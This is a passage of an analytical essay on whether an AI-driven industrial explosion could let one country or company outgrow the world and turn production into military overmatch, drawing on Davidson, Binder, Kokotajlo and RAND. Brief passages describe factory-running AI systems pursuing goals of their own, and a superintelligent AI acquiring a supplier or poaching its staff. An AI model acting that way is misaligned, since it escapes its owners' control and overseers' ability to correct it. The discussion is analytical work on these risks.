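| Energy use equals all sunlight reaching the Earth | 173,000 | 8,600 | 13.1 |
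| Surface reaches the boiling point of water | 440,000 | 22,000 | 14.4 |

The table probably places each of the three lower temperature limits about one doubling too late. These limits are based on an unchanged atmosphere, but warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Solar panels don't add heat in the same way as fusion, since the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway. On pale desert sand, though, a dark panel can add about as much heat as the electricity it generates, because the sand would have reflected more of the light.

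Energy use could double perhaps five or six times before waste heat warmed the planet by a degree. That would take five or six years if energy use doubled every year, or about two decades if it doubled every three and a half years. Output could grow somewhat more than energy use if industry became more efficient, but the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy, so for those metals the gain would be at most one more doubling.

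Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that solar power on Earth could increase energy capture about 3,000-fold. That would require capturing a third of the sunlight reaching the planet, ten times the energy Binder's film could generate from all the land. They add that solar power in space could provide another billionfold increase. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) notes that beaming this power down to Earth would not avoid the heat limit. Factories would therefore have to move into space to use much of it.

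## Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Energy use on Earth could double perhaps six to ten more times before waste heat becomes dangerous. If every country grew at the same rate, their relative sizes would stay the same. To end up with most of the world's output, a country would have to start well before the others or grow faster.

### What a head start is worth

Suppose two countries have equal output, and each can double its output every year after automating. If one automates two years before the other, it will be four times as large when the other starts. Binder gives this fourfold lead as the value of a two-year head start. But the ratio then stays at four, even after ten more years in which both countries grow about 1,000-fold.

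A head start multiplies the leader's relative size by 2^(head start / doubling time). A two-year head start multiplies it by 16 if output doubles every six months, but only by 1.9 if output doubles every 26 months, as in Binder's slower case with consumption. The advantage would also take time to appear. In Binder's simple model of a robot sector inside the old economy, total output is only 17% higher after two years, so a rival who started then would face a country that looked barely ahead.

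A leader can steadily pull away from other countries only by growing faster, for example by consuming less and reinvesting more. In Binder's example, two countries start out equal, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After ten years, the first would be 55 times as large as the second. Over a decade, the willingness to reinvest could therefore matter more than a two-year head start.

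In a January 2026 podcast, Forethought discusses whether a country with twice a rival's GDP could have a 30-year technological lead. An economy growing at ordinary rates takes roughly that long to double, and much of the growth comes from better technology. But a country that doubled its output by copying its existing factories would not have improved its technology.

### If growth speeds up

Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that a country's lead would widen by itself if growth were superexponential. Without attacking anyone, the country might then gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Davidson describes the essay as speculative and sets aside how other countries might respond with force.

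In the simplest version, a country's growth rate rises in proportion to its own output Y:

dY/dt = 0.1Y²

With time t in years, a country with an output of 1 grows at 10% a year and a country with an output of 0.5 grows at 5%. If Y₀ is the starting output, the solution is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − 0.1Y₀t)

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
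| 8 | 5 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 9.5 | 20 | 0.95 | 21 |

After nine years, a twofold lead has grown to elevenfold. The larger country's output would reach infinity in year 10, so the equation must stop holding before then, but the lead could already be enormous. By the time the larger country had grown 300-fold, the smaller one would only have doubled.

The smaller country is always ten years behind. It reaches an output of 1 in year 10 and an output of 10 in year 19. In a similar example from Davidson, a country 50% larger than another is about 14 years ahead at today's growth of 3% a year. If it were still 14 years ahead when output doubled every two years, it would be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

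This assumes that size alone determines how fast a country grows. If AGI and robots let both countries double their output yearly from the same date, a country with a 50% lead would be only seven months ahead. Binder's model keeps production methods fixed, so large and small countries grow at the same rate and the larger country's percentage lead stays the same. The experience curve in Davidson and Hadshar's work favours the country that has built more, but only if other countries can't learn from what it builds.

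### Trade and the need for half the world

Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world GDP. If the other countries traded only with each other, they would form the larger economy and would outgrow it. Davidson therefore concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. A country with less than half also has a weak bargaining position, because its share would shrink if it refused to trade.

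Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise the US share of world GDP above half. Britain's share rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's also rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 72%. The same calculation puts China's share at two-thirds. Britain's rise took four centuries and began from a tiny share, so it is a weak guide to what a country with a quarter of the world economy could do in a decade.

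Allies could reach the threshold sooner. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5% of world GDP. That figure includes services, though, and these countries make well under half of the world's manufactured goods.

No country or bloc makes everything it needs. Without the Dutch company ASML, for example, the United States would have to work out for itself how to build EUV machines. Davidson imagines a break in trade that cuts everyone's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of world output and could soon recover, since tripling output takes about 19 months if it doubles yearly and 11 days if it doubles weekly. Recovery would take far longer if the break came early in the transition, because the first doubling alone might take four years. The leader would also need everyone's losses to be about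 equal to keep its share. If a bloc with half of world output were cut to a third of its output while the others were cut only to half of theirs, its share would drop to 40%.

Davidson expects that a leader could avoid most of this cost by separating gradually, or by threatening to separate to get better terms. The winning bloc might also split. If 51 equal partners outgrew the other 49, 26 of them could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology might hold such a bloc together, and that a single country would face less risk of splitting because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

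### Copying the leader

Davidson thinks the most convincing objection is that technology spreads between countries. The equation above assumes that a country learns only from its own production. If each country learned as much from the other's production as from its own, both would grow at a rate of 0.1 times their combined output, and a twofold lead would stay twofold. If only some of the knowledge spread, the lead would still widen, but by less with each doubling.

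Countries that are behind can grow faster than the leaders, as Japan and later China did in the twentieth century, because they can adopt methods others have already developed. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training techniques, and just by announcing its o1 model, OpenAI made similar systems easier to reproduce. A rival can also buy a robot and take it apart to copy its design.

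Much of the new industry might be outside the United States from the start, because AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are abroad. Davidson imagines American AI showing German workers how to build robots in German factories. Those robots would then build more robots in Germany, where the government could tax them. If several American companies sold AI, competition would hold down its price and leave German firms with much of the profit.

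The US government could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors. Each sale makes both firms richer but also spreads knowledge that reduces America's future share of world output, which the seller has no reason to consider. Davidson concludes that the United States could outgrow the world only if it made an unusually determined effort to keep its technology at home. The most likely form of that effort is an alliance that extends today's export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

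Forethought has discussed why poor countries might also stop catching up with rich ones. Cheap labour is one of the main things poor countries offer foreign investors, and it would be worth little once robots did the work. Countries with plenty of sunlight, ore and open land might attract factories instead.

### Whether a small country or a company could do it

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and lead author of the forecast AI 2027, thinks Davidson overestimates how fast others could copy the leader's technology, because people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If the leader's technology advanced 100 times faster than normal, a copy that took six months to make would be behind by 50 years of progress at the normal rate. Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying too. Kokotajlo answered that only the leader would have superintelligent AI, at least for the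 first few months.

Davidson conceded much of this. In a fast intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster and much more cleverly. But software progress would eventually slow, and followers would then get AI of about the same quality. They could still catch up if industry had years of growth left. Kokotajlo doubts they would have that long, and expects the leader to control more than half of the relevant industry by the time followers have comparable AI.

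Kokotajlo also argued that even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the world if it had superintelligence six months before anyone else and nobody attacked or blockaded it, though he called this scenario unlikely. Such a country would be seriously short of land. Covering all of Israel's roughly 22,000 square kilometres with Binder's solar film would generate about 0.9 terawatts, or 4% of the world's present energy use. For more energy, Israel would need nuclear power on a huge scale, or land, sea or space beyond its borders.

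Davidson considered a company that had the only advanced AI, $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months before others caught up. If its capital doubled every month, it would end up with $512 trillion, just enough to overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. It would have only $1.7 trillion if its capital doubled once a year.

Davidson first bet against doubling that fast immediately after AGI. He later decided to count the nine months from when the intelligence explosion slows, which gives the company better AI and more time to improve its robots. He considers success more plausible on that timeline but would still bet against it. In one of his more plausible cases, the company starts with $250 billion and a six-month lead. Its capital would have to double every 17 days on average, about as fast as Binder's untested solar system doubles under ideal conditions.

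A company would also need help from other companies such as ASML, which could refuse to sell it chipmaking machines and wait a few months for a second customer with equally good AI. Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligent AI could get around a refusal by buying ASML, hiring away its staff or going directly to its suppliers. Davidson expects replacing ASML to take many months, because ASML built its factories with years of its suppliers' output.

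Binder and Kokotajlo mostly disagree about how much could happen in six months. Binder's model assumes that construction takes half a year, so nothing ordered on the first day would be working before then. A small country or a company would therefore need technology far beyond today's to outgrow the rest in that time, such as the nanotechnology that Kokotajlo gives more than a 5% chance of arriving within three months of superintelligence. With known methods, the contest would take years, and existing industry would matter a great deal.

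### The United States and China

China is well ahead of the United States in existing industry. The last column of the table shows the head start the United States would need to match China if both countries had equally good AI and doubled their output every year.

| 2024 | United States | China | Head start needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world manufacturing, by value | about 17% | about 28% | 9 months |
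| Electricity generated (terawatt-hours) | about 4,400 | about 10,100 | 14 months |
| Crude steel (million tonnes) | about 80 | about 1,000 | 3.6 years |

China also installs about nine times as many industrial robots a year as the United States. Steel output exaggerates China's industrial lead, because much of its steel has gone into apartment blocks and the United States can import what it needs. Electricity output is probably the better guide, since it takes longest to expand in Binder's model. If China's electricity output stayed constant, the United States would need nearly five years to match it, assuming half-year lags and 50% saving.

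In ITIF's *US National Power Industries Are in Deep Jeopardy* (2025), Robert Atkinson describes a decades-long Chinese campaign to displace American industry and weaken US allies. Among those allies, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Britain make roughly another quarter of the world's manufactured goods. Together with the United States, they produce more than China but less than half of the world total.

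The United States is ahead in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described China as "trailing substantially" in a clip played on Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* By late 2026, however, the two countries' best publicly available models were only months apart. Semafor reported in June that Chinese laboratories had turned to low-cost AI instead of the cutting edge, which would be a weakness in a race to AGI but might help a country trying to put AI in every factory. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns Americans not to assume that today's strengths will last, because China will use different strengths as the technology changes.

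The United States might also limit Chinese growth by restricting chips. Fedasiuk, who teaches at Georgetown University, argues in an interview in *FP Week in Review 46* that computing power will be central to competition between the two countries. Robots and automated offices both need chips, and China can't buy the EUV machines used to make the most advanced ones. It could use older kinds of chip and more electricity, which it has in greater supply.

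### Losing the race to AGI and winning the industrial one

On these figures, China could reach AGI second and still build more than the United States. A country can steal, imitate or buy a rival's software, but it has to build its own power stations. Suppose the United States automated a year before China, and each country's electricity output then doubled every year. American output would reach 8,800 terawatt-hours before China's began to grow, still below China's starting 10,100, and China would stay about 15% ahead. The first doubling would probably take longer than a year, so the American gain in that year would be much smaller.

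Forethought has also discussed whether authoritarian governments have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. They can override local objections to mines or power lines and hold down consumption. China already invests about 40% of its GDP, roughly twice the American share. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) puts the cost of permits to American manufacturers at $7.9 billion a year. That is small compared with the more than $2.5 trillion of value the industry adds, but delay would cost far more in an economy that could double every year. By Binder's estimates, if new buildings took an average of six months to come into use in one country and two years in the other, the ratio between the two economies would double about every three and a half years.

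But authoritarian governments can also force investment into things nobody needs, as the empty apartment blocks in some Chinese cities show. AI might help planners calculate what to build, though one listener to the podcast doubted that it could replace prices entirely, because prices also reveal what people want. Knowing what people want would matter less in an economy that mainly built machines for other machines. Democracies can also build quickly. American factories made about 16 times as many military aircraft in 1944 as in 1940, while the government controlled scarce metals and voters accepted the sacrifice. Democracies would find it harder to impose such measures in peacetime, so their growth might depend on how threatened they felt.

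### Industry in space

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the solar system's resources could produce far more than all the others put together. Forethought treats claiming resources in space as a separate way to outgrow the rest of the world. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources if others expanded at the same pace. It would get more if the first to arrive could keep others out.

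Space could also make a temporary lead permanent. Rivals could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology on Earth, unless it had already claimed 90% of the solar system's energy by then.

The United States is far ahead in space launch. In a November podcast from Forethought (2026), Avi Parrack and Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the country around 99% of the world's launch capacity once the company's Starship rocket is flying. They also ask whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. Semafor reported that China had not yet developed a reusable rocket. Delian Asparouhov, who founded a company to make medicines in orbit, told Semafor that whoever succeeds in low Earth orbit "basically wins the rest of the solar system".

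It seems premature to count on space for a decisive lead. Rockets would carry only the first machines, and growth after that would depend on factories that could copy themselves from material on the Moon or asteroids, which nobody has built. Commenting on *3 stages of competition for the long-term future*, Davidson guessed that growth on Earth could decide the outcome before anyone needed space. Based on the estimates of land and waste heat, output on Earth could probably grow a few hundredfold. That is enough for a decisive lead if the leader's growth keeps speeding up, but not if every country's output doubles at the same pace.

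### Whether governments would allow it

Binder argues that no country could refuse an industrial explosion for long. If the United States gave up robots and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep robots and AI out of every other country, and the temptation would never go away.

The pressure to allow robots would be strong after a few years. If one country allowed them and its economy doubled in four years and then every two years, while an equally large neighbour banned them and grew at 2% a year, the first economy would be 13 times as large as the second after ten years. But total output would hardly change in the first two years, so a ban would sacrifice little output at the time governments would have to decide.

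Binder's claim that such an economy could be built almost anywhere also overlooks how few companies can make advanced chips. The governments that control sales of the EUV machines used to make these chips could slow other countries until someone else can build the machines. Mines, steelworks and power stations are visible from satellites, so an agreement on industrial growth might be easier to check than one on software. Such an agreement would be harder to keep once many countries had robots that could make more robots.

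Governments can act quickly when they are worried. In 2026, the United States placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Semafor reported that concern about Chinese access drove the decision. The controls were temporary, which suggests that commercial pressure is strong too.

Local opposition could slow growth even if no one intends it to. Residents in many parts of the United States already fight data centres and power lines. According to Forethought, Binder found yearly doubling even under heavy regulation, but slow permits alone would add about five months to each doubling. Safety rules need not slow growth nearly as much. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that their effect on the race is so small that even its direction is uncertain.

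People also disagree about whether China would slow down if the United States did. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin rejects the common assumption that China would not. *China won't win the AI race* notes that even people who don't expect one side to dominate may see gradual industrial gains as a reason to race, but argues that countries should do what they can to coordinate instead. Binder makes a good case that unilateral restraint would eventually fail. His case that a joint agreement would also fail is weaker, because he assumes that outsiders could get the chips.

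### Who would control the output

A country can outgrow the rest of the world while most of its people gain nothing. Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and Binder argues that this need has helped keep rulers accountable. Where oil pays for the state, rulers can often ignore the public. If machines produced the wealth and did the fighting, every government could be in that position.

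Norway remains a democracy despite its abundant oil, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found any. Automation might likewise do the least harm where courts, elections and a free press already work well. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions as an unlikely but serious outcome, in which AGI concentrates the world economy in very few hands.

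A small group might also seize power deliberately. A coup has always needed many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. Davidson argues in a podcast interview, *Highlights*, that advanced AI would remove the need for most of them. Such a group could also ban profitable exports to keep technology at home, which a democracy would struggle to do. A country could therefore outgrow the world most easily under conditions that are among the worst for its own people.

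A company, rather than a government, might outgrow the rest. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI, which could be a company or a group of countries, might gradually become a world government in practice. Davidson points out that a company's own government would have strong reasons to stop it long before then, because the company's factories could also make weapons.

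All these cases assume that the AI systems running the factories do what their owners want. If the systems pursued goals of their own, the country with the most robots would have the most to lose, because its mines, power stations and factories would already depend on those systems. Competition makes this outcome more likely because it gives each country a reason to hand over control before it knows how the systems will behave.

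MacAskill and Moorhouse propose acting before the intelligence explosion begins, by spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. No single government or company could then cut off the rest, though more countries could also start an industrial explosion.

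## How more production could become conventional military overmatch

A country that outgrew its rivals could turn some of its extra output into weapons and might achieve conventional overmatch, meaning non-nuclear forces so superior that an opponent cannot expect to resist them. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories producing "millions of missile interceptors; billions of drones". Binder argues that an automated economy could produce more of every kind of weapon than any rival. Such an economy would need no defence workers and ever fewer soldiers, so a small country with automated industry could have more firepower than a much more populous one without it.

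Aschenbrenner's argument depends mainly on better weapons, while Binder's depends only on quantity. Aschenbrenner expects AIs doing research to make a century of military progress in less than a decade, with mass production as an extra advantage. He thinks this lead would be decisive even against nuclear forces.

In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale lists "industrial capture" among the ways AI might let one actor dominate the world, alongside drone swarms, cyberweapons and nanotechnology, but does not analyse it. To have a decisive strategic advantage by Pimpale's standard, an actor must be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and must plausibly be willing to do so. A country could win a war without meeting this standard.

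### From extra output to an arsenal

Extra output helps only if a government spends it on arms. The United States spends about 3% of its GDP on defence, compared with about 40% at the height of the Second World War. Suppose a two-year head start has given a country four times its rival's output. If the leader spends 3% of its output on arms, the rival can match it by spending 12%, but if the leader spends 30%, the rival would need to spend 120%, which is more than it produces.

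Weapons also compete with new factories for steel and machinery. An economy that doubles every year when it reinvests its whole surplus (the output left after replacing worn-out capital) would double only every two years if it put half the surplus into arms. After four years, it would have spent 4.3 times its original yearly surplus on weapons. If it instead bought no weapons for three years and spent the whole surplus on them in the fourth, it would spend 8 times the original surplus. Waiting nearly doubles the arsenal, but the country adds nothing to its defences for three years while its neighbours can see its industry growing.

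Factories then have to switch to weapons, as American carmakers did after 1940. Drones are a fairly easy case because they share motors, batteries and cameras with civilian goods. Missiles and explosives are harder because they come from a few specialised plants. A country may also depend on foreign materials and parts. This is one reason RAND's Matan Chorev, interviewed in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, expects major powers to find it harder than they hoped to turn AI into dominance.

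Most of these weapons would also have to work without crews. Robot factories might build a million aircraft in a few years, but no air force could train a million pilots in that time. The country would still have to get the weapons to the fighting, keep them supplied and use them well enough to win.

### Lanchester's square law

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of what numbers are worth in battle during the First World War. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives it by assuming that every unit can always aim at an enemy unit. Let R and G be the numbers of red and green units still fighting, and let r and g be the number of enemy units that each one destroys per day. Then

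dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

rR² − gG² = constant

A side's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units, and the stronger side wins. The number is squared because each extra unit adds firepower and also gives the enemy another target to destroy.

Suppose red has four units and green has one, but green's unit is nine times as effective. Red's strength is 1 × 4² = 16 and green's is 9 × 1² = 9. The difference of 7 stays constant throughout the fight, so red wins with √7 units left, or about 2.65, which is 66% of its original force.

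If both sides had equally good weapons, a fourfold lead in numbers would give the larger side 16 times the strength of the smaller one. It would destroy the smaller side while losing about 3% of its own force. This is the best case for overmatch through production alone.

The square law fails when units can't find targets or can't all fight at once. If each side fires at random into an area where it knows the enemy is hiding, a larger force also gives the enemy more to hit. Under this linear law, strength rises in proportion to numbers instead of their square. The linear law also applies to hand-to-hand fighting in which only the front ranks can reach each other.

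MacKay also reports D. S. Hartley's analysis of many past battles, which implies that a force's strength rises as its numbers to the power of only 0.7. Switching between the rules reverses the outcome of the example.

| Strength rises with | Four units against one that is nine times as effective | Numerical lead needed to beat ninefold quality |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers squared | Larger side wins with 66% left | More than 3 to 1 |
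| Numbers | Smaller side wins with 56% left | More than 9 to 1 |
| Numbers to the power of 0.7 | Smaller side wins with 61% left | More than 23 to 1 |

None of these rules predicts battles well. Researchers have fitted such models to the Second World War tank battle of Kursk and Ardennes campaign, and the best exponents vary enormously from one battle to another. MacKay finds this unsurprising, because battles with good records tend to be series of small engagements rather than the constant mass slaughter the equations describe.

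Space also limits how many units can fight. *Drones and the changing character of war*, an article from the US Army War College, points out that concentrating forces stops helping once there is no room for more units. A country with a hundred times as many drones as its opponent could not use them all at once on the same stretch of front.

### RAND's case for cheap robots

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report led by Zachary Burdette (2026), uses the square law to argue for buying many cheap robots instead of a few advanced aircraft. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes the report's main example, in which 950 cheap drones fight 300 advanced autonomous fighters that are each nine times as lethal.

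The drones narrowly win. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so about 300 drones survive. With 900 drones, the battle would be a draw, and if the fighters were 11 times as lethal as the drones instead of 9, the fighters would win.

The ninefold figure comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang. Burdette and colleagues suggest that this is about as large an advantage as any side could get against a sophisticated opponent, and three times as many Mustangs would have cancelled it. American pilots avoided the kind of contest the model describes by shooting down many of the Me 262s near their airfields, where the jets were slow and vulnerable.

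In the past, the side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more in total. AI changes this because autonomous aircraft need no cockpits, life support or pilot training, and an air force could store them for years like missiles. The RAND team estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. Even if each J-20 were nine times as effective, three robots could match it for about 64% of the price.

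Cost estimates for experimental aircraft tend to rise once air forces add requirements, and cheap aircraft generally have less range and carry fewer weapons. Good weapons can also help without destroying anything, for example by forcing enemy aircraft to stay too far away to be useful. CSBA's *Quality Has a Quality All Its Own* calls this "virtual attrition." According to the RAND summary published by Homeland Security News Wire, advanced systems would still have important roles.

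RAND's argument supports Binder's in one respect. If RAND is right, the number of machines a country can build matters more than the number of pilots it can train. But cheap robots also help weaker countries. If a weapon costing a few thousand dollars can destroy something worth millions, an opponent with a quarter of the leader's output can still do a great deal of damage.

### The Gulf War and the importance of skill

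In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that how an army uses its forces matters more than its numbers or technology. Modern firepower is so lethal that troops survive only if they spread out, use cover, keep reserves and coordinate different kinds of units. Armies that do this well can withstand much better weapons. In Biddle's data on wars since 1900, having the larger economy or army predicts the winner only a little better than a coin toss.

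Both sides of this debate cite the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the difference in losses to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, sensors and aircraft. The ground war took 100 hours, after more than five weeks of bombing.

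Whatever the explanation, the outcome shows the risk of judging forces by counting their weapons. The coalition destroyed about 100 Iraqi tanks for each one it lost, although many of them fell to aircraft. If that ratio measured the difference in quality between the two forces, Iraq would have needed about ten times as many tanks as the coalition to win under the square law. The ratio is also more than ten times the limit that Burdette and colleagues suggest for a fight against a sophisticated opponent.

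Iraq's army was not sophisticated, and Biddle thinks this explains much of the result. In his 1996 article *Victory Misunderstood*, he argued that American technology was so effective because Iraqi units made serious mistakes, such as digging poor defensive positions and failing to post sentries. American losses rose sharply when analysts corrected these mistakes in computer simulations of 73 Easting, one of the war's tank battles.

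More recent evidence also supports Biddle's emphasis on skill. LB.ua's *Як аналітики RAND бачать можливу війну між НАТО і РФ* (2025) summarises RAND's lessons from the war in Ukraine, one of which is that competence matters at least as much as technology. Another is that constant surveillance and precise weapons have made attacking harder, which makes it harder for a country to use a production lead to conquer others.

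AI could weaken this objection, because an army could copy skill as software. Once an AI had learned to direct a hundred robots well, the same program could direct thousands of other groups, whereas human officers take years to train. But the first armies to rely on such AI would have no combat experience, and an AI that did well in exercises might make mistakes against an opponent trying to confuse it.

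Biddle's statistics also come mostly from wars in which neither side had close to a hundred times the other's resources. They are a strong reason to doubt that a twofold or fourfold lead in production would be decisive, but much weaker evidence about a country whose production had doubled six or seven more times than its opponent's.

### Distance, supply and hidden targets

Taiwan is about 160 kilometres from mainland China and more than 10,000 from California. Most small drones can fly only a few dozen kilometres, so the United States would need ships, aircraft and bases to bring them within range. Global Security Review argues that cheap drones favour a defender because a force sent from overseas has expensive ammunition that is hard to replace.

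In the example of four units against one, suppose only half of the larger force reaches the battle. Its strength falls from 16 to 4, below the single unit's 9, and it loses. It also loses if all four units arrive in two separate pairs. The single unit has 75% of its original force left after beating the first pair and 33% after beating the second.

Supply matters in a similar way. In one of MacKay's extensions of the model, the effectiveness of each fighting unit is proportional to the number of support units behind it. If an army has S support units and P fighting units, its strength is proportional to (S/P) × P², or S × P. Quadrupling the weapons without adding trucks, repair crews or communications multiplies strength by 4 instead of 16. An industrial explosion could produce plenty of trucks, and robots could drive them, but ports and roads near the fighting would take time to build and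 would be obvious targets.

An attacker must also find its targets. The RAND report expects AI to improve both searching, by combining data from many sensors, and hiding. It describes "fog of war machines", which would coordinate decoys and false radio traffic to confuse the other side. If a defender had nine convincing decoys for every real target, an attacker that couldn't tell them apart would need ten times as many weapons. Decoys are cheap, so a country with a quarter of the attacker's output could probably afford them.

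According to ScienceBlog, the RAND team supports this by pointing out that combining sensor data is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because computers solve many ordinary cases of NP-hard problems well enough to be useful. A better reason to expect hiding to work is that even a superintelligent AI can't analyse information it doesn't have.

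The leader would also have to protect its own economy. A robot industry would depend on power stations, transmission lines and data centres that are large, fixed and easy to find. A rival with far fewer weapons could slow the growth that gave the leader its advantage by attacking these sites, even if it could not win a war.

### What recent wars show about production

Russia's economy is roughly ten times the size of Ukraine's, yet Ukraine had fought Russia almost to a standstill by July 2026, according to an NDTV opinion column, *America's Battlefield Dominance Is Under Serious Threat*. Foreign help explains part of this. RAND analysts cited by LB.ua concluded that neither side could have fought for long without its allies, so the resources behind the two armies were much closer to equal than the two economies were. A country trying to outproduce an opponent would also have to outproduce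 anyone willing to supply that opponent.

The column reports that Ukraine produces and launches 4 million drones a year and the US Army buys 50,000, even though the American economy is about 150 times as large. Much of the difference comes from need, since Ukraine is fighting for its survival. Ukraine also relies heavily on Chinese parts. Economic size is a poor guide to how many weapons a country has when a war begins.

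Drones have caused most of Russia's casualties in Ukraine, according to the column, but they haven't given either side a decisive advantage. CNAS (2024), an American defence think tank, explained that each side quickly copied the other's innovations, because many of the parts and designs were commercial. Drones were also mostly small and still had human pilots, so their effects were local. Better autonomy could make their effects less local, but it would not stop an opponent from copying.

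Some weapons are much easier to mass-produce than others. The table compares how quickly the United States has expanded, or plans to expand, production or purchases.

| Weapon | Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| US Army drones | 50,000 a year to a planned 340,000 in 2027 | About 4 months, if the Army meets the target within a year |
| 155 mm artillery shells | 14,000 a month in early 2022 to about 40,000 in 2025 | About 2 years |
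| Newest Patriot interceptors | 600 a year to a planned 2,000 over seven years | About 4 years |

The plan for drones may be too optimistic. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. News reports put the number delivered by the deadline in the hundreds. The Army had also aimed to make 100,000 shells a month by October 2025. These programmes used ordinary factories with human workers, so they can't show how fast robots could make weapons, but slow contracts and changing requirements would delay a robot factory too.

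Money is becoming less of a limit. *From Slogan to Standard* (Benitez, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has requested $54 billion to expand autonomous drone warfare. The full amount would buy almost 11 million drones at $5,000 each. But Benitez argues that the Pentagon still needs to define the "affordable mass" it wants to buy. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop et al., 2026) argues that the department also has to make its culture more agile and innovative. The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, which may help by putting its separate drone efforts under one organisation.

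### The war with Iran

The American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026 came closer to a contest between a very strong country and a much weaker one. In the essay *خسارة حرب المستقبل* ("Losing the War of the Future"), Scharre (2026) describes how the United States controlled the air and carried out more than 13,000 strikes in 39 days. Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, killing seven American service members and destroying or damaging at least eight aircraft. One was a $300 million E-3 radar plane, of which the United States has only 15 left.

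Stopping these attacks used up weapons much faster than factories could replace them. By the NDTV column's estimate, the United States used about half of its Patriot interceptors and most of its THAAD interceptors, which defend against ballistic missiles, and will need years to rebuild its stocks. In a short war, a country with enormous factories but small stocks could run out of interceptors before its production advantage mattered.

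A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, while an Iranian Shahed drone costs $7,000 to $35,000. Firing one interceptor at each of the 4,400 drones would have cost $17.6 billion, more than 100 times as much as the drones themselves. Defenders have cheaper ways to shoot down drones, but a fourfold lead in output would be of little use to a country that had to spend 100 times as much as its attacker.

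At the same price, even one million of Aschenbrenner's "millions of missile interceptors" would cost $4 trillion, or about an eighth of American GDP. An industrial explosion could make this affordable, since it would enlarge the economy and probably lower the price of each interceptor. But it would have to be well under way first, and doubling the electricity supply just once might take four years.

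Scharre concludes that the United States is losing its technological edge because cheap drones and AI are available to almost everyone. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) also predicts that new discoveries will spread rapidly to American rivals. It argues that leading in AI is essential but not enough, and that the government has only a short time to turn each advance into military strength. Factories spread more slowly than discoveries, which supports Binder's argument.

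### Winning battles and holding territory

When Scharre wrote the essay, Iran still controlled the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers, despite its losses. The United States was far stronger by every measure but had not achieved its aims. Air power could destroy Iranian targets but could not make the government give in.

Occupying a country is harder still. American forces took Baghdad in about three weeks in 2003 and then fought an insurgency for years. By a common rule of thumb, an occupier needs about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. For a country with Iran's population of roughly 90 million, that means 1.8 million people, more than the active American military.

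Robots might remove this limit once factories were making millions of capable humanoids a year. Aschenbrenner expects that a dictator with superintelligence could police a population with millions of robots, which would never refuse an order. Policing a foreign country would be harder, because the robots would have to identify opponents whom the population had strong reasons to protect. Occupiers have usually relied on local officials and informers to identify opponents, and mass surveillance might replace only some of them.

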